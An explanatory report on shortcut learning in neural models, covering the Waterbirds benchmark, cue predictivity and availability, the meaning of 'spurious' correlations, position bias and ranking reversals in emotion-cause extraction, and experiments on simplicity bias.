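# Shortcut learning in neural models: why easy cues can outrank better-supported evidence

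## What is a shortcut, and how does it differ from evidence?

Shortcut learning is a common failure of machine-learning models, especially neural networks. The model learns to predict a label from examples by relying on a property that accompanies the right label in the training data but does not make it right. Its predictions are good while new data resemble the training data, but fail once the property no longer accompanies the label.

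*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gathers cases from many fields. One image classifier recognised cows on grassland but missed them on beaches because it relied on grass to identify them. Another network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals.

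A cue, or feature, is any property of the input that a model can use to predict the label. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. Core evidence is the part of the input that makes the label correct and keeps predicting it when conditions change. For the cow classifier, grass is the shortcut and the animal is the core evidence.

### Training, scores and rankings

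Supervised training starts from labelled examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, paired with the right answer. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. In a task with two labels, it turns each input into a score s, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts that score into a probability for the label designated as positive. A score of zero gives a probability of one half and marks the decision boundary. The network predicts the positive label for scores above zero and the negative label for scores below it.

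Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Classification usually uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right label. This loss is 0.01 when the probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. If s is the network's score and y is +1 for the positive label and −1 for the negative, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−ys)). The product ys, called the margin, measures how far the score lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, and the loss shrinks as it grows.

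Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all training examples. The formula contains no term for why a cue works. A cue that gives the right label for 95 examples in 100 lowers the average steeply, whether it is core evidence or an accident of data collection.

Sorting candidates by the same scores gives a ranking. In *They Are Not the Same*, Pan, Xia and Chan (2026) study models that rank utterances in a conversation by the model's confidence that each one caused a speaker's emotion. A dense retriever, a search model that turns queries and documents into vectors, ranks documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Only the order matters in a ranking, so a wrong candidate with a probability of 0.4 ranks above a right one with 0.3, even though a classifier with its boundary at 0.5 would reject both.

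### The Waterbirds task

The standard illustration of a shortcut is an artificial dataset. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds showing either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". The bird's body determines the label, but the background usually matches it, because 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land.

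Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, and *ExMap* (2024) lists the number of images in each. In *Just Train Twice* (2021), the majority groups are the two in which bird and background match, and the minority groups are the two in which they clash. More generally, majority groups contain the training examples that the shortcut labels correctly, and minority groups contain those it labels incorrectly.

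| Group | Kind | Training images | Test images | Label from background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | majority | 3,498 | 2,255 | right |
| Landbird on water | minority | 184 | 2,255 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | minority | 56 | 642 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | majority | 1,057 | 642 | right |

A rule that predicts the kind of bird from the background alone is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. On the test set, where Sagawa and colleagues spread each kind of bird evenly over the two backgrounds, it is right on exactly half. Its accuracy on the group where it does worst, called worst-group accuracy, is zero.

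Real networks rely partly on the shortcut and partly on the evidence, to varying degrees. A ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, classified every training image correctly and reached an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%. It had learned a good deal about birds but still relied on the background.

Sagawa and colleagues weighted the groups by their share of the training data, so the 97.3% average estimates accuracy on a test set with the same mix of groups. Waterbirds on land would make up 1.2% of the images in such a set, so a network could get every one of them wrong and lose only 1.2 percentage points. A test set of 1,000 images would contain about twelve of them, too few for a reliable estimate of accuracy on that group, and without a record of the backgrounds nobody would know which twelve to examine.

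If a shortcut gives the right answer on every case in a test set, the test cannot reveal it, however large the set is. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, where position and shape always gave the same answer. Its accuracy fell to chance on pictures where position no longer indicated the shape, because it had learned positions instead of shapes. Exposing a shortcut requires a conflict test, which uses cases where the easy cue and the core evidence point to different answers.

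Geirhos and colleagues built their 2020 definition on this gap. They started from all possible decision rules and narrowed the set in stages: first to rules that solve the training data, then to rules that also solve a test drawn from the same distribution, and finally to the intended solution, which also works on data that differ systematically from the training data. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the ordinary test but fail on the systematically different data. Parts of the phenomenon already had names, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. The 2020 paper provided a common description, though Geirhos and colleagues conceded that which solution counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder".

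Waterbirds has flaws. Some of its original labels were wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also uses a version with corrected labels. *SpurLens* (2025) cautions that models not trained on Waterbirds may make mistakes because the pasted birds look odd, not because of the backgrounds. Waterbirds is still suitable for its original purpose, comparing training methods. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) checked whether each benchmark produces unequal accuracy across groups under ordinary training, separates good methods from bad, and agrees with benchmarks of similar difficulty. Waterbirds passed all three checks, while several other benchmarks failed at least one.

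### Predictivity and availability

A network can rely on a cue that is right 95% of the time even when the same picture contains a better one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a cue that help explain why.

Predictivity is how often a cue agrees with the label in the training data. If the sign of a cue z indicates one label or the other, its predictivity is the probability that the label y equals sign(z). The Waterbirds background has an overall predictivity of 0.95, but a land background is right 98.4% of the time and a water background only 85.2%, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. Answering "landbird" for every training image would be right 77% of the time. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a mathematical study of what networks learn first, found that the surplus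 of landbirds acted as a second shortcut early in training. For a waterbird on land, both the background and the surplus point to the wrong answer.

Availability is how easily a model can extract and use a cue, regardless of how predictive the cue is. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird agreed with the label 99% of the time, and varied how often the background agreed with it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images with a mismatched background dropped far more than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. Predictivity alone cannot explain a drop that large, so they concluded that the background is more available than the bird. Because this argument works by elimination, it needs support from experiments that measure and manipulate availability directly.

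Availability also depends on the model. Bell and colleagues give the example of a network that sees only shades of grey and trains on coloured digits, which cannot use colour even if colour predicts the label very well. In their account, the harm from a shortcut depends on how strongly it is associated with the label, how hard it is to learn, and how hard the intended target is to learn. Their Waterbirds experiments fit this account, since the background shortcut mattered less when visual noise covered the background and more when it covered the bird. A cue's availability and its correlation with the label are not wholly independent in practice, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* found that measured availability rose with that correlation.

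### Reliable cues and supported candidates

"Better supported" can describe either a cue that is more reliable across a whole dataset or a candidate for which a particular input contains evidence.

Suppose an image shows a gull in front of a bamboo forest. Across the training data, a land background strongly predicts a landbird, so if fog hid the bird, the forest would be legitimate evidence and "landbird" would be the best guess. But the gull is in plain view, so the supported answer is "waterbird", and the background adds nothing, however well it predicts the label in other images.

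Suppose a model ranks many such pictures by how likely they are to show a waterbird. The gull in the forest is a supported candidate because the input contains real evidence for it somewhere. A landbird pasted onto an ocean is unsupported but shortcut-compatible because it has the easy cue. A gull on the ocean is both supported and shortcut-compatible, so its score reveals little about which cue the model used. If the model scores the landbird on the ocean above the gull in the forest, that is a ranking reversal, meaning an unsupported candidate ranks above a supported one.

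In text, the easy cues are typically nearness and lexical overlap, the share of words that two texts have in common. Nearness can be a very good cue. *Generation or Judgement?* (2026) reports that in three collections of conversations, 87.0% to 93.9% of the annotated causes of an emotion are in the emotional utterance itself or the four before it. These figures don't measure how often a near utterance is a cause. If an emotion has a single cause, at least four of those five utterances are not the cause.

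Deciding whether an utterance is supported requires reading the conversation. Pan and colleagues count an utterance as support if it triggers the emotion, or if removing it would make the emotion harder to understand. Being nearby or on the same topic is not enough. Of the 86,075 pairs of utterances they labelled, 85% had no support of either kind. These labels involve judgement. On 330 borderline cases, annotators working blind agreed 82% of the time.

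### The trouble with "spurious"

Many papers call a shortcut a "spurious correlation". *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, explains that in statistics this means two variables go together by coincidence or because a third influences both. Machine-learning researchers rarely use the phrase that way. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) read 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 4% of them. More often, papers called a correlation spurious if it failed to generalise to new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), was harmful (28%), or was one a human would not use (18%), and many mixed several of these definitions. The statistical definition, by contrast, includes some correlations that are stable and useful for prediction, such as the one between the height of the tide and the brightness of the night, which both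 depend on the moon.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows a similar split with restaurant reviews. Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive review, even though replacing it with "sushi" would not change the sentence's sentiment. Suppose also that "is delicious" and "isn't delicious" are equally common. "Delicious" on its own then predicts nothing, yet replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the sentiment. So how well a word predicts the label doesn't show whether changing the word would change the label. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the subject as well as counts. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that the label depends on some features researchers call spurious, so a model should not simply ignore them.

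Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, still find no unified formal definition of a shortcut, only three complementary ones based on changed data, causation and sensitivity to tiny alterations of the input. Their own definition is broad enough that, given a core feature, they can prove that every imperfect model has at least one shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks during training, and carries none in deployment. Taken literally, this excludes the Waterbirds background, because the bird already determines the label and the background adds no information. The background qualifies only if "core feature" means the information the network has extracted about the bird, which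 is incomplete.

This report uses the most common definition of a shortcut, a cue that fails to generalise. Bell and Wang object that researchers seldom specify which new data they have in mind, and no correlation survives every conceivable change. A cue is therefore a shortcut only relative to a stated change. For Waterbirds, the change is an even spread of birds over backgrounds. The designers decided that background should not count, though a birdwatcher might reasonably use habitat as a clue. Similarly, nearness in conversation is a good cue while causes stay close to the emotions they explain, but it becomes a shortcut in conversations where the cause appears much earlier.

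## Can a model score an unsupported candidate above a supported one?

Emotion-cause extraction is the task of finding what caused an emotion expressed in a text. It is a good place to look for models ranking an unsupported candidate above a supported one, because a reader can check each candidate's support. Researchers knew that models relied on how near a candidate was to the emotion well before they compared the scores of supported and unsupported candidates.

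### Position bias in emotion-cause data

A widely used early benchmark for finding the causes of emotions in text consists of 2,105 passages of Chinese city news, split into clauses. In *An Experimental Study of The Effects of Position Bias*, Ding and Kejriwal (2020) found that 54% of the causes were in the clause just before the emotion and another 24% were in the emotion clause itself. They then had a program pick one clause per passage at random, weighted by how often causes appeared in each position. Without access to the text, it reached an F1 of 54.3, against 56.0 for the best of the early systems built on linguistic rules and common-sense knowledge. F1 combines precision, the share of proposed causes that are right, with recall, the share of real causes that the system finds, and a perfect score is 100.

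Neural networks scored between 68 and 76, but they too depended on position. Ding and Kejriwal removed passages with causes in the most common positions until four positions held roughly equal shares of the causes. On this balanced collection, the best of three networks fell from 76.2 to 54.5, and the other two fell to about 40. Only 779 passages remained, so a shortage of training data may explain part of the drop.

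The skew comes partly from how news is written. News writers often put the cause right before the reaction, with phrases such as "after hearing", and Ding and Kejriwal traced about half of the causes in the preceding clause to such cue words. The benchmark's creators probably added to the skew by searching for emotion words and keeping only a few clauses on either side, which left little room for distant causes.

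Yan, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Position Bias Mitigation*, altered the test passages but not the training data. They swapped a clause in a typical cause position with the clause that an existing model linked least to the emotion. The F1 of three existing networks fell by a relative 23% to 32%, while that of their own network, which also links clauses through a common-sense knowledge base, fell by 17%. Swapping clauses also disrupts the story, so position may not explain all of the loss. *Multi-Granularity Semantic Aware Graph Model for Reducing Position Bias* (2022) avoids this problem by leaving the text unchanged and splitting the test documents into those with a single cause at most one clause away from the emotion, and all the rest.

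Accuracy figures of this sort show that networks depend on position. Only a comparison of the scores themselves can show whether a nearby clause without evidence outscores a distant one with evidence.

### Direct causes, context and unsupported pairs

Pan, Xia and Chan made that comparison for conversations in May 2026, using IEMOCAP, a collection of recorded dialogues between two people. They worked with pairs of utterances. Each pair consists of a target, the utterance whose emotion needs explaining, and a candidate, which is either the target itself or an earlier utterance. An earlier project, ConvECPE, had labelled each pair yes or no for whether the candidate causes the target's emotion. Their dataset, *IEMO-MECP*, keeps the same pairs and gives each pair one of three roles.

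| Role | Criterion | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | The candidate triggers, states or explains the emotion | 8,635 |
| Context | The candidate does not trigger the emotion, but without it the emotion would be harder to interpret | 4,346 |
| Unsupported | The candidate offers too little evidence for either role | 73,094 |

In one dialogue, a speaker is excited about a beautiful campus. Another remark, that the area is safe, counts as context because the speaker has already given the reason for the excitement and the remark only adds background. Neither "cause" nor "non-cause" fits this pairing of remark and emotion well. ConvECPE had marked 805 of the context pairs as causes and the other 3,541 as non-causes.

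Pan, Xia and Chan used OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, to draft the roles. Members of the author team then reviewed the pairs where the draft, the old label and the rest of the dialogue were likely to conflict. The final roles differ from the draft for 6% of all pairs and for 29% of those that ConvECPE had marked as causes. People judged every context pair, but most of the unsupported pairs (70,649) have that role by default, so a few may contain evidence that nobody looked for.

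The blind check on borderline cases gives some reassurance, though its annotators were also on the author team. Pairwise agreement was 89% on unsupported pairs, 81% on direct causes and 77% on context. Of the 85 disagreements the team analysed, 52 were between direct cause and context. Ranking reversals depend on the distinction between some support and none, which annotators found easier to make than the one between direct cause and context.

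### The stress test

Pan, Xia and Chan trained the models for their main experiment on the old yes-or-no labels. The simplest was RoBERTa, a pretrained language model with about 125 million parameters. Three others added sound, video or both. They then compared three groups of pairs from the unedited dialogues. The figures for RoBERTa are averages over three training runs, and distance is counted in utterances.

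| Group | Pairs | Mean distance | Mean lexical overlap | Mean score | Accepted as causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, word-sharing, unsupported | 1,489 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.302 | 29.0% |
| Distant direct causes | 92 | 9.6 | 0.07 | 0.139 | 11.6% |
| Context that ConvECPE marked as non-causes | 854 | 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.105 | 7.5% |

On average, the unsupported pairs scored more than twice as high as the distant causes. Sound and video made almost no difference. In the three models that used them, the unsupported pairs averaged 0.292 to 0.302, the distant causes 0.143 to 0.147, and the context pairs 0.115 to 0.119.

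How much we can conclude from these averages depends on which pairs are in each group. The training labels marked the context pairs as non-causes, so a low score is correct by those labels, and the distant direct causes are the fairer comparison. But the labels do not explain the whole gap. ConvECPE had also marked practically all of the unsupported pairs as non-causes (only 24 of the 9,145 pairs it marked as causes ended up unsupported), yet RoBERTa scored the near unsupported pairs almost three times as high as the context pairs.

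The group of distant causes has only 92 pairs. If these were independent, a 95% confidence interval for their acceptance rate would run from about 5% to 18%, still well below 29%. Pairs from the same conversation are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The distant causes are also extreme cases, about one in twenty of the direct causes in the test data.

The average distance in the unsupported group is 0.3. Distances are whole numbers, so at most 35% of these pairs can have a distance of one or more, and at least 65% must pair an utterance with itself. An utterance shares all its words with itself, which would also explain the very high lexical overlap. Consistent with this, the study's appendix reports 7,433 self-pairs in the whole dataset, of which 4,639 are unsupported, and a proportional share for the test dialogues would be about 1,000.

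So the typical "nearby, lexically similar" candidate in this test is the target utterance itself, scored as its own cause, rather than a neighbouring remark that reuses its words. The annotation rules count a self-pair as a direct cause only when the utterance contains its own event, reason or appraisal, as in an angry complaint that mentions the lost luggage. An angry outburst without a reason is unsupported. Since 38% of all self-pairs are direct causes, it is reasonable for a model that cannot tell the two kinds of utterance apart to score both fairly high. The average scores are still reversed, but the result is narrower than the group's name suggests, and it does not show how often a neighbouring utterance outscores a distant cause.

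Averages also don't show how often an individual unsupported candidate scores above a supported one, but the acceptance rates give a rough bound. If we draw one near unsupported pair and one distant cause at random, RoBERTa accepts the unsupported pair and rejects the cause in about 26% of draws (0.290 × 0.884), so the unsupported pair certainly scores higher in those. It does the opposite in about 8% (0.116 × 0.710). The acceptance rates don't determine the order in the other two thirds, so the unsupported pair could score higher in anywhere from 26% to 92% of draws. These draws also mix candidates from different conversations, whereas a real ranking compares candidates for the same target.

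### How much the models take from the text

In a stricter comparison, Pan, Xia and Chan matched each context pair with an unsupported pair that had the same distance, lexical overlap, candidate length, speaker relation, target emotion and original label, so the easy cues could not separate the two. The yes-or-no models scored the context pairs only 0.020 to 0.023 higher. Models trained on all three roles did somewhat better, giving the context role a probability 0.040 to 0.050 higher for the context pairs. The models evidently extract a little from the text beyond the easy cues. The small gap is unsurprising for the yes-or-no models, which had learned to reject most context. Matching direct causes in the same way would show more about how well the models use the text.

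Pan, Xia and Chan also tested how well a model's decisions can be predicted from the surface features of a pair. For each trained model, they fitted small auxiliary models, called probes, that received the distance, position in the dialogue, speakers, emotion labels, utterance lengths and lexical overlap, but none of the words. The probes predicted which pairs a model would accept with an AUC between 0.83 and 0.86, meaning that they ranked an accepted pair above a rejected one about 85% of the time.

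It is easy to read too much into that number, because distance does predict causes, so even perfectly correct decisions would be partly predictable from structure. The probes also explained less than 30% of the variance in the models' scores, so the text may have influenced the rest. However, giving the probe for RoBERTa the original cause label as well raised the explained variance only from 28% to 30%. Most of the variation that structure left unexplained therefore had little to do with whether ConvECPE had marked the pair as a cause.

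A simple baseline supports the same conclusion. Pan, Xia and Chan fitted a logistic regression to assign the three roles from the distance alone. It did better on both kinds of supported pair than RoBERTa, which had the text.

| Model | F1, direct cause | F1, context | F1, unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 47.4 | 22.0 | 75.5 |
| RoBERTa, text | 40.3 | 17.2 | 88.8 |
| M³HG, text and sound | 56.7 | 26.8 | 90.3 |

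M³HG, a network that represents the conversation as a graph, had the highest average across the three roles. It beat the distance rule on all three, but by less than five points on context.

### Reversals within one conversation

*Generation or Judgement?* compares candidates for the same target, which the stress test does not do. Its experiments include the ConvECPE dialogues and use a larger model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to answer yes or no for one pair at a time. For every target, the score of each real cause is compared with the score of each non-cause. When the candidates are the target and the four utterances before it, the real cause scores no higher than the non-cause in 13.7% of these comparisons. When every utterance in the conversation is a candidate, the figure drops to 2.4%, because most of the added candidates are distant non-causes that the model easily scores below the real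 cause.

Even a small error rate per comparison can produce many wrong rankings, because a long conversation contains many non-causes that could outscore a real cause. When the whole conversation supplied the candidates, at least one non-cause tied with or outscored a real cause for 49.9% of the targets in ConvECPE. The figures for the other two collections of conversations, ECF and RECCON, were 25% and 30%.

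These are reversals of every kind, including those between two near candidates. The acceptance rates bear more directly on distance.

| Collection | Near non-causes accepted | Distant or later causes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ConvECPE | 42.7% | 30.5% |
| ECF | 14.3% | 27.0% |
| RECCON | 12.5% | 22.3% |

On ConvECPE, the model is more likely to accept a nearby candidate that is not a cause than a real cause that comes five or more utterances before the target or comes after it. This matches the pattern from the stress test on the same dialogues, but with a model about sixty times the size of RoBERTa. The pattern does not appear on the other two collections, so it does not hold for emotion-cause models in general.

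### When a reversal is the best guess

A small calculation with invented figures shows how either the supported or the unsupported candidate can rank higher. Suppose that 30% of near candidates are causes but only 2% of far ones. The odds that a candidate is a cause (the chance that it is, divided by the chance that it isn't) are then 3/7 for a near candidate and 1/49 for a far one. Reading the text multiplies these odds by some factor. Suppose the factor for a model that reads well is 50 when the text contains evidence for the candidate and 0.1 when it does not, and the corresponding factors for a model that reads poorly are 3 and 0.7.

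| Model and candidate | Odds before reading | Factor | Odds after reading | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reader, far supported | 0.020 | 50 | 1.02 | 50.5% |
| Good reader, near unsupported | 0.429 | 0.1 | 0.043 | 4.1% |
| Poor reader, far supported | 0.020 | 3 | 0.061 | 5.8% |
| Poor reader, near unsupported | 0.429 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 23.1% |

Both readers start from the same base rates and treat evidence as a reason to raise the odds. But the good reader ranks the supported candidate far above the unsupported one, while the poor reader ranks the unsupported one higher.

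In general, write O_near and O_far for the odds before reading, and L_present and L_absent for the factors that the text contributes with and without evidence. The unsupported near candidate wins when O_near × L_absent is greater than O_far × L_present, or equivalently when

L_present / L_absent < O_near / O_far.

The right-hand side is the advantage that nearness gives, here 21. The left-hand side is how sharply the model separates evidence from its absence, which is 500 for the good reader and about 4.3 for the poor one. A classifier's score is the logarithm of the odds, so factors that multiply the odds add to the score. Nearness gives the unsupported candidate a lead of about 3.0, and the text shifts the difference back toward the supported candidate by 6.2 for the good reader and 1.5 for the poor one.

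Nearness can favor a candidate much more strongly in real conversations. The counts in *Generation or Judgement?* put the odds that a candidate is a cause about 94 times higher for near candidates than for the rest on ConvECPE, 41 times higher on ECF and 35 times higher on RECCON. ConvECPE is also the only one of the three collections where near non-causes had a higher acceptance rate than distant causes. The condition predicts this order, but three collections cannot confirm it, and they differ in other ways.

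The condition also explains why a reversal can be rational, even though it puts a candidate with no evidence above one with evidence. The poor reader barely detects the difference, and given the little it does detect, 23% and 6% are the correct probabilities. Among near candidates whose text looks this unpromising to the model, 23% really are causes, so it would be wrong more often if it always put the far candidate first. The model extracts evidence poorly but combines what it extracts with the base rates correctly.

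This defence holds only while the base rates stay the same. If causes lie further back than they did in the training data, a model that still uses the old odds makes avoidable mistakes. The defence also takes it as given that the model reads poorly. If the model could have learned to read better but training did too little to encourage this, each ranking may be sensible while the training is at fault. Finally, a good forecast is not an explanation, and Pan, Xia and Chan have in mind tools that present such scores to users as explanations. In customer service, for instance, the reason for a caller's anger may be an unresolved complaint from much earlier, and a high score based mainly on nearness is of little help there.

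The models in the stress test may not be good forecasters in this sense, because Pan, Xia and Chan gave the rarer label extra weight in training, which tends to push its scores above the true probabilities. In the idealised calculation, this weight multiplies every candidate's odds by the same factor, so it cancels out of the condition and does not change the ranking.

Designers of emotion-cause systems also rely on nearness when they limit the candidates. *Generation or Judgement?* reports that considering only the target and the four utterances before it raised F1 on ConvECPE from 46.9 to 57.5, even though this excluded 13% of the causes. Pan, Xia and Chan (2026), in *Agent-Guided Evidence Acquisition for Emotion-Cause Pair Extraction*, consider the five utterances before the target, the target itself and the two after it. This window contains 98.4% of the causes in the ECF test data. They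 instruct the model that relative position alone is not sufficient to accept or reject a candidate, but the model never considers candidates outside the window. In terms of the condition, O_far is zero for those candidates, so no amount of textual evidence can lead the model to select them. Performance within the window is also far from perfect. The larger fine-tuned models in these experiments, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, reach an F1 of about 67 on ECF and 50 on a Chinese collection.

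### Training on three roles

If poor reading causes reversals, better training signals might help. In *Learning Robust Pair Confidence for Multimodal Emotion-Cause Pair Extraction*, Pan, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual loss, cross-entropy, treats each emotion-cause pair mostly on its own, so it puts little direct constraint on how much more confident a model is in a real cause than in its closest rivals. A real cause can then score barely higher than a strong non-cause, or get its score from incidental parts of the conversation. They propose a method that acts on this confidence only during training.

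*IEMO-MECP* changes the labels instead, using three roles. A yes-or-no scheme requires a model to treat context either as a cause or as irrelevant, and a separate label for context avoids this. To test whether this helps with the original task, Pan, Xia and Chan trained models on the three roles and converted the predictions back to yes or no, counting predicted context as "no". F1 on the original labels rose from 37.6 to 39.1 for RoBERTa and by 2.2 to 2.8 points for the versions with sound or video, but fell slightly for a model that used sound alone. When predicted context counted as "yes", the text-based models did worse than before, which suggests that context is a distinct role and not a weaker form of cause.

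The gain is in detecting direct causes. The stress test covers only models trained on yes-or-no labels, so it doesn't show whether three roles make reversals rarer. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because when Pan, Xia and Chan fitted their probes to the three-role models, structure alone predicted which pairs a model would label as context with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, about as well as it had predicted the yes-or-no decisions.

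## What makes one cue easier for a network to learn than another?

How often an easy cue outranks better evidence depends partly on how well the model extracts that evidence, which is often harder to extract than the cue. For example, the distance between two utterances is a single number, while the evidence that one caused the other lies in the meaning of many words. Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of availability, or how easy a cue is to extract, in natural data, because cues that differ in availability usually differ in how predictive they are too. Much of what they know about availability therefore comes from artificial data, where they can make a cue easier to extract without making it more predictive.

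### Two cues with adjustable availability

For each example in their artificial data, Hermann and colleagues drew two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Both follow bell curves of the same width, centred on +μ when the label is positive and on −μ when it is negative. A larger μ moves the two classes further apart, so the sign of the number matches the label more often. This match rate, called predictivity, is 0.90 when μ is 1.28 and 0.85 when μ is 1.04.

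The network receives these numbers only indirectly, as part of a list x of 100 values:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

The random directions w_s and w_c determine how each hidden number spreads over the 100 values. The amplification factors α_s and α_c set the size of each contribution. Amplification imitates a cue that recurs throughout the input or varies over a wide range. It adds no information, because anyone who knows the directions and factors can recover both numbers exactly. The other way to change availability is nesting, which passes a cue through one or more random nonlinear layers before it enters the sum. A network then has to undo those layers to recover the cue.

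Even a statistically optimal classifier makes some use of the shortcut, because both numbers carry information about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relies on the shortcut than the optimal classifier does. They ran each trained network on 900 combinations of z_s and z_c and compared its decisions with the sign of each number. The resulting reliance score is +1 for a network that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. Shortcut bias is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's.

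When the two cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they could also favour a less predictive cue. In the setting Hermann and colleagues chose for further tests, the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85, against 0.90 for the core feature, but was 64 times as large, and the networks were biased towards it. The optimal classifier for these data gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut, which corresponds to a reliance score of roughly −0.67. A network can therefore have a moderate positive bias relative to this classifier and still rely mainly on the core feature.

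The bias grew with the number of layers in the network. It also depended on the activation function, the operation that each unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs. Networks with purely linear units were almost unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units, such as ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero, was enough to produce a bias. Like amplification, nesting the core feature more deeply increased the bias towards the shortcut when both cues were equally large.

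### Why nonlinear networks respond to size

A mathematical argument explains the contrast between linear and nonlinear networks, at least for shallow ones. Training a very wide network is approximately the same as using a kernel method, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The kernel is the formula for similarity, and it depends on the network's architecture. Hermann and colleagues calculated how much the predictions change when one cue becomes slightly larger or smaller. With a linear kernel, the predictions are equally sensitive to both cues, whatever their amplification. With the kernel of a ReLU network, they are more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 whenever

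a_1 μ_1 > a_2 μ_2,

where a is the amplification of a cue and μ is the quantity that sets its predictivity. The product aμ is half the distance between the average positive and the average negative example, measured along that cue in the input. A cue can increase this distance by being more predictive or just by being larger, and the condition treats both in the same way. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, an amplification of about 1.24 is enough to tip the balance.

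The formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, which may be tiny near the tipping point. Its derivation assumes that examples lie close to their class averages and replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a simpler approximation. The formula covers only networks with one hidden layer, so it does not explain why additional layers made the bias stronger.

### Size and consistency in images

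The number of pixels a cue covers in a picture is the natural counterpart of amplification. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on pictures of a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape encoding one of the hidden numbers. When both colours were equally predictive, the bias towards the circle rose with its size relative to the square. With a circle four times as large as the square, the network remained biased towards the circle even when its colour was less predictive.

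They then altered the images in Waterbirds, where they had earlier inferred that the background was more available by ruling out predictivity. Networks classified birds on mismatched backgrounds more accurately after the researchers enlarged the birds, deleted patches of background, removed its colour, blurred it or added noise. This evidence is more direct, but it isolates availability less well than amplification does. Heavy noise or large deletions can make it harder for any classifier to tell land from water, which reduces the information in the background as well as its availability.

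Even a tiny cue can be easy to learn. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed a single pixel in every training image of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, using the same colour and position for all images of a class. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images classified only 15.6% of normal test images correctly, compared with 94.0% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. The rest of each training image was unchanged, so the network could still have learned the features that gave 94.0% accuracy in ordinary training.

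Wu and colleagues chose each pixel so that its new colour differed strongly and consistently from the colours it replaced. A tiny cue can evidently be very available if it stands out and looks the same every time. Changing the number of pixels in a cue is therefore a useful way to vary its availability in an experiment, but pixel count is a poor general definition of availability.

### Simple rules and complex rules

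Cues also differ in the complexity of the rule that connects them to the label. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple functions, and researchers have often credited it for neural networks' ability to generalise. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a cue's simplicity by counting the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. For the paper's simplest cue, one threshold separates the positive examples from the negative ones. For a more complex cue, positive and negative examples alternate in five bands along a line, so a classifier needs four thresholds.

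Shah and colleagues gave networks one simple cue and up to 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. The networks used only the simple cue. Randomising all 249 complex cues left every positive example ranked above every negative one, while randomising the simple cue reduced the ranking to chance. Networks could learn the complex cues, and reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the simple cue.

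In one set of pictures, each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks classified these pictures from the digit alone, even though one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only cue.

In a more damaging version, the simple cue allowed only 95% accuracy, while every complex cue allowed 100%. Networks still relied on the simple cue alone and got about 95% of the test examples right, fewer than they would have without it. Conditions were the same in training and testing, so the networks' choice was not the best way to predict from the available information.

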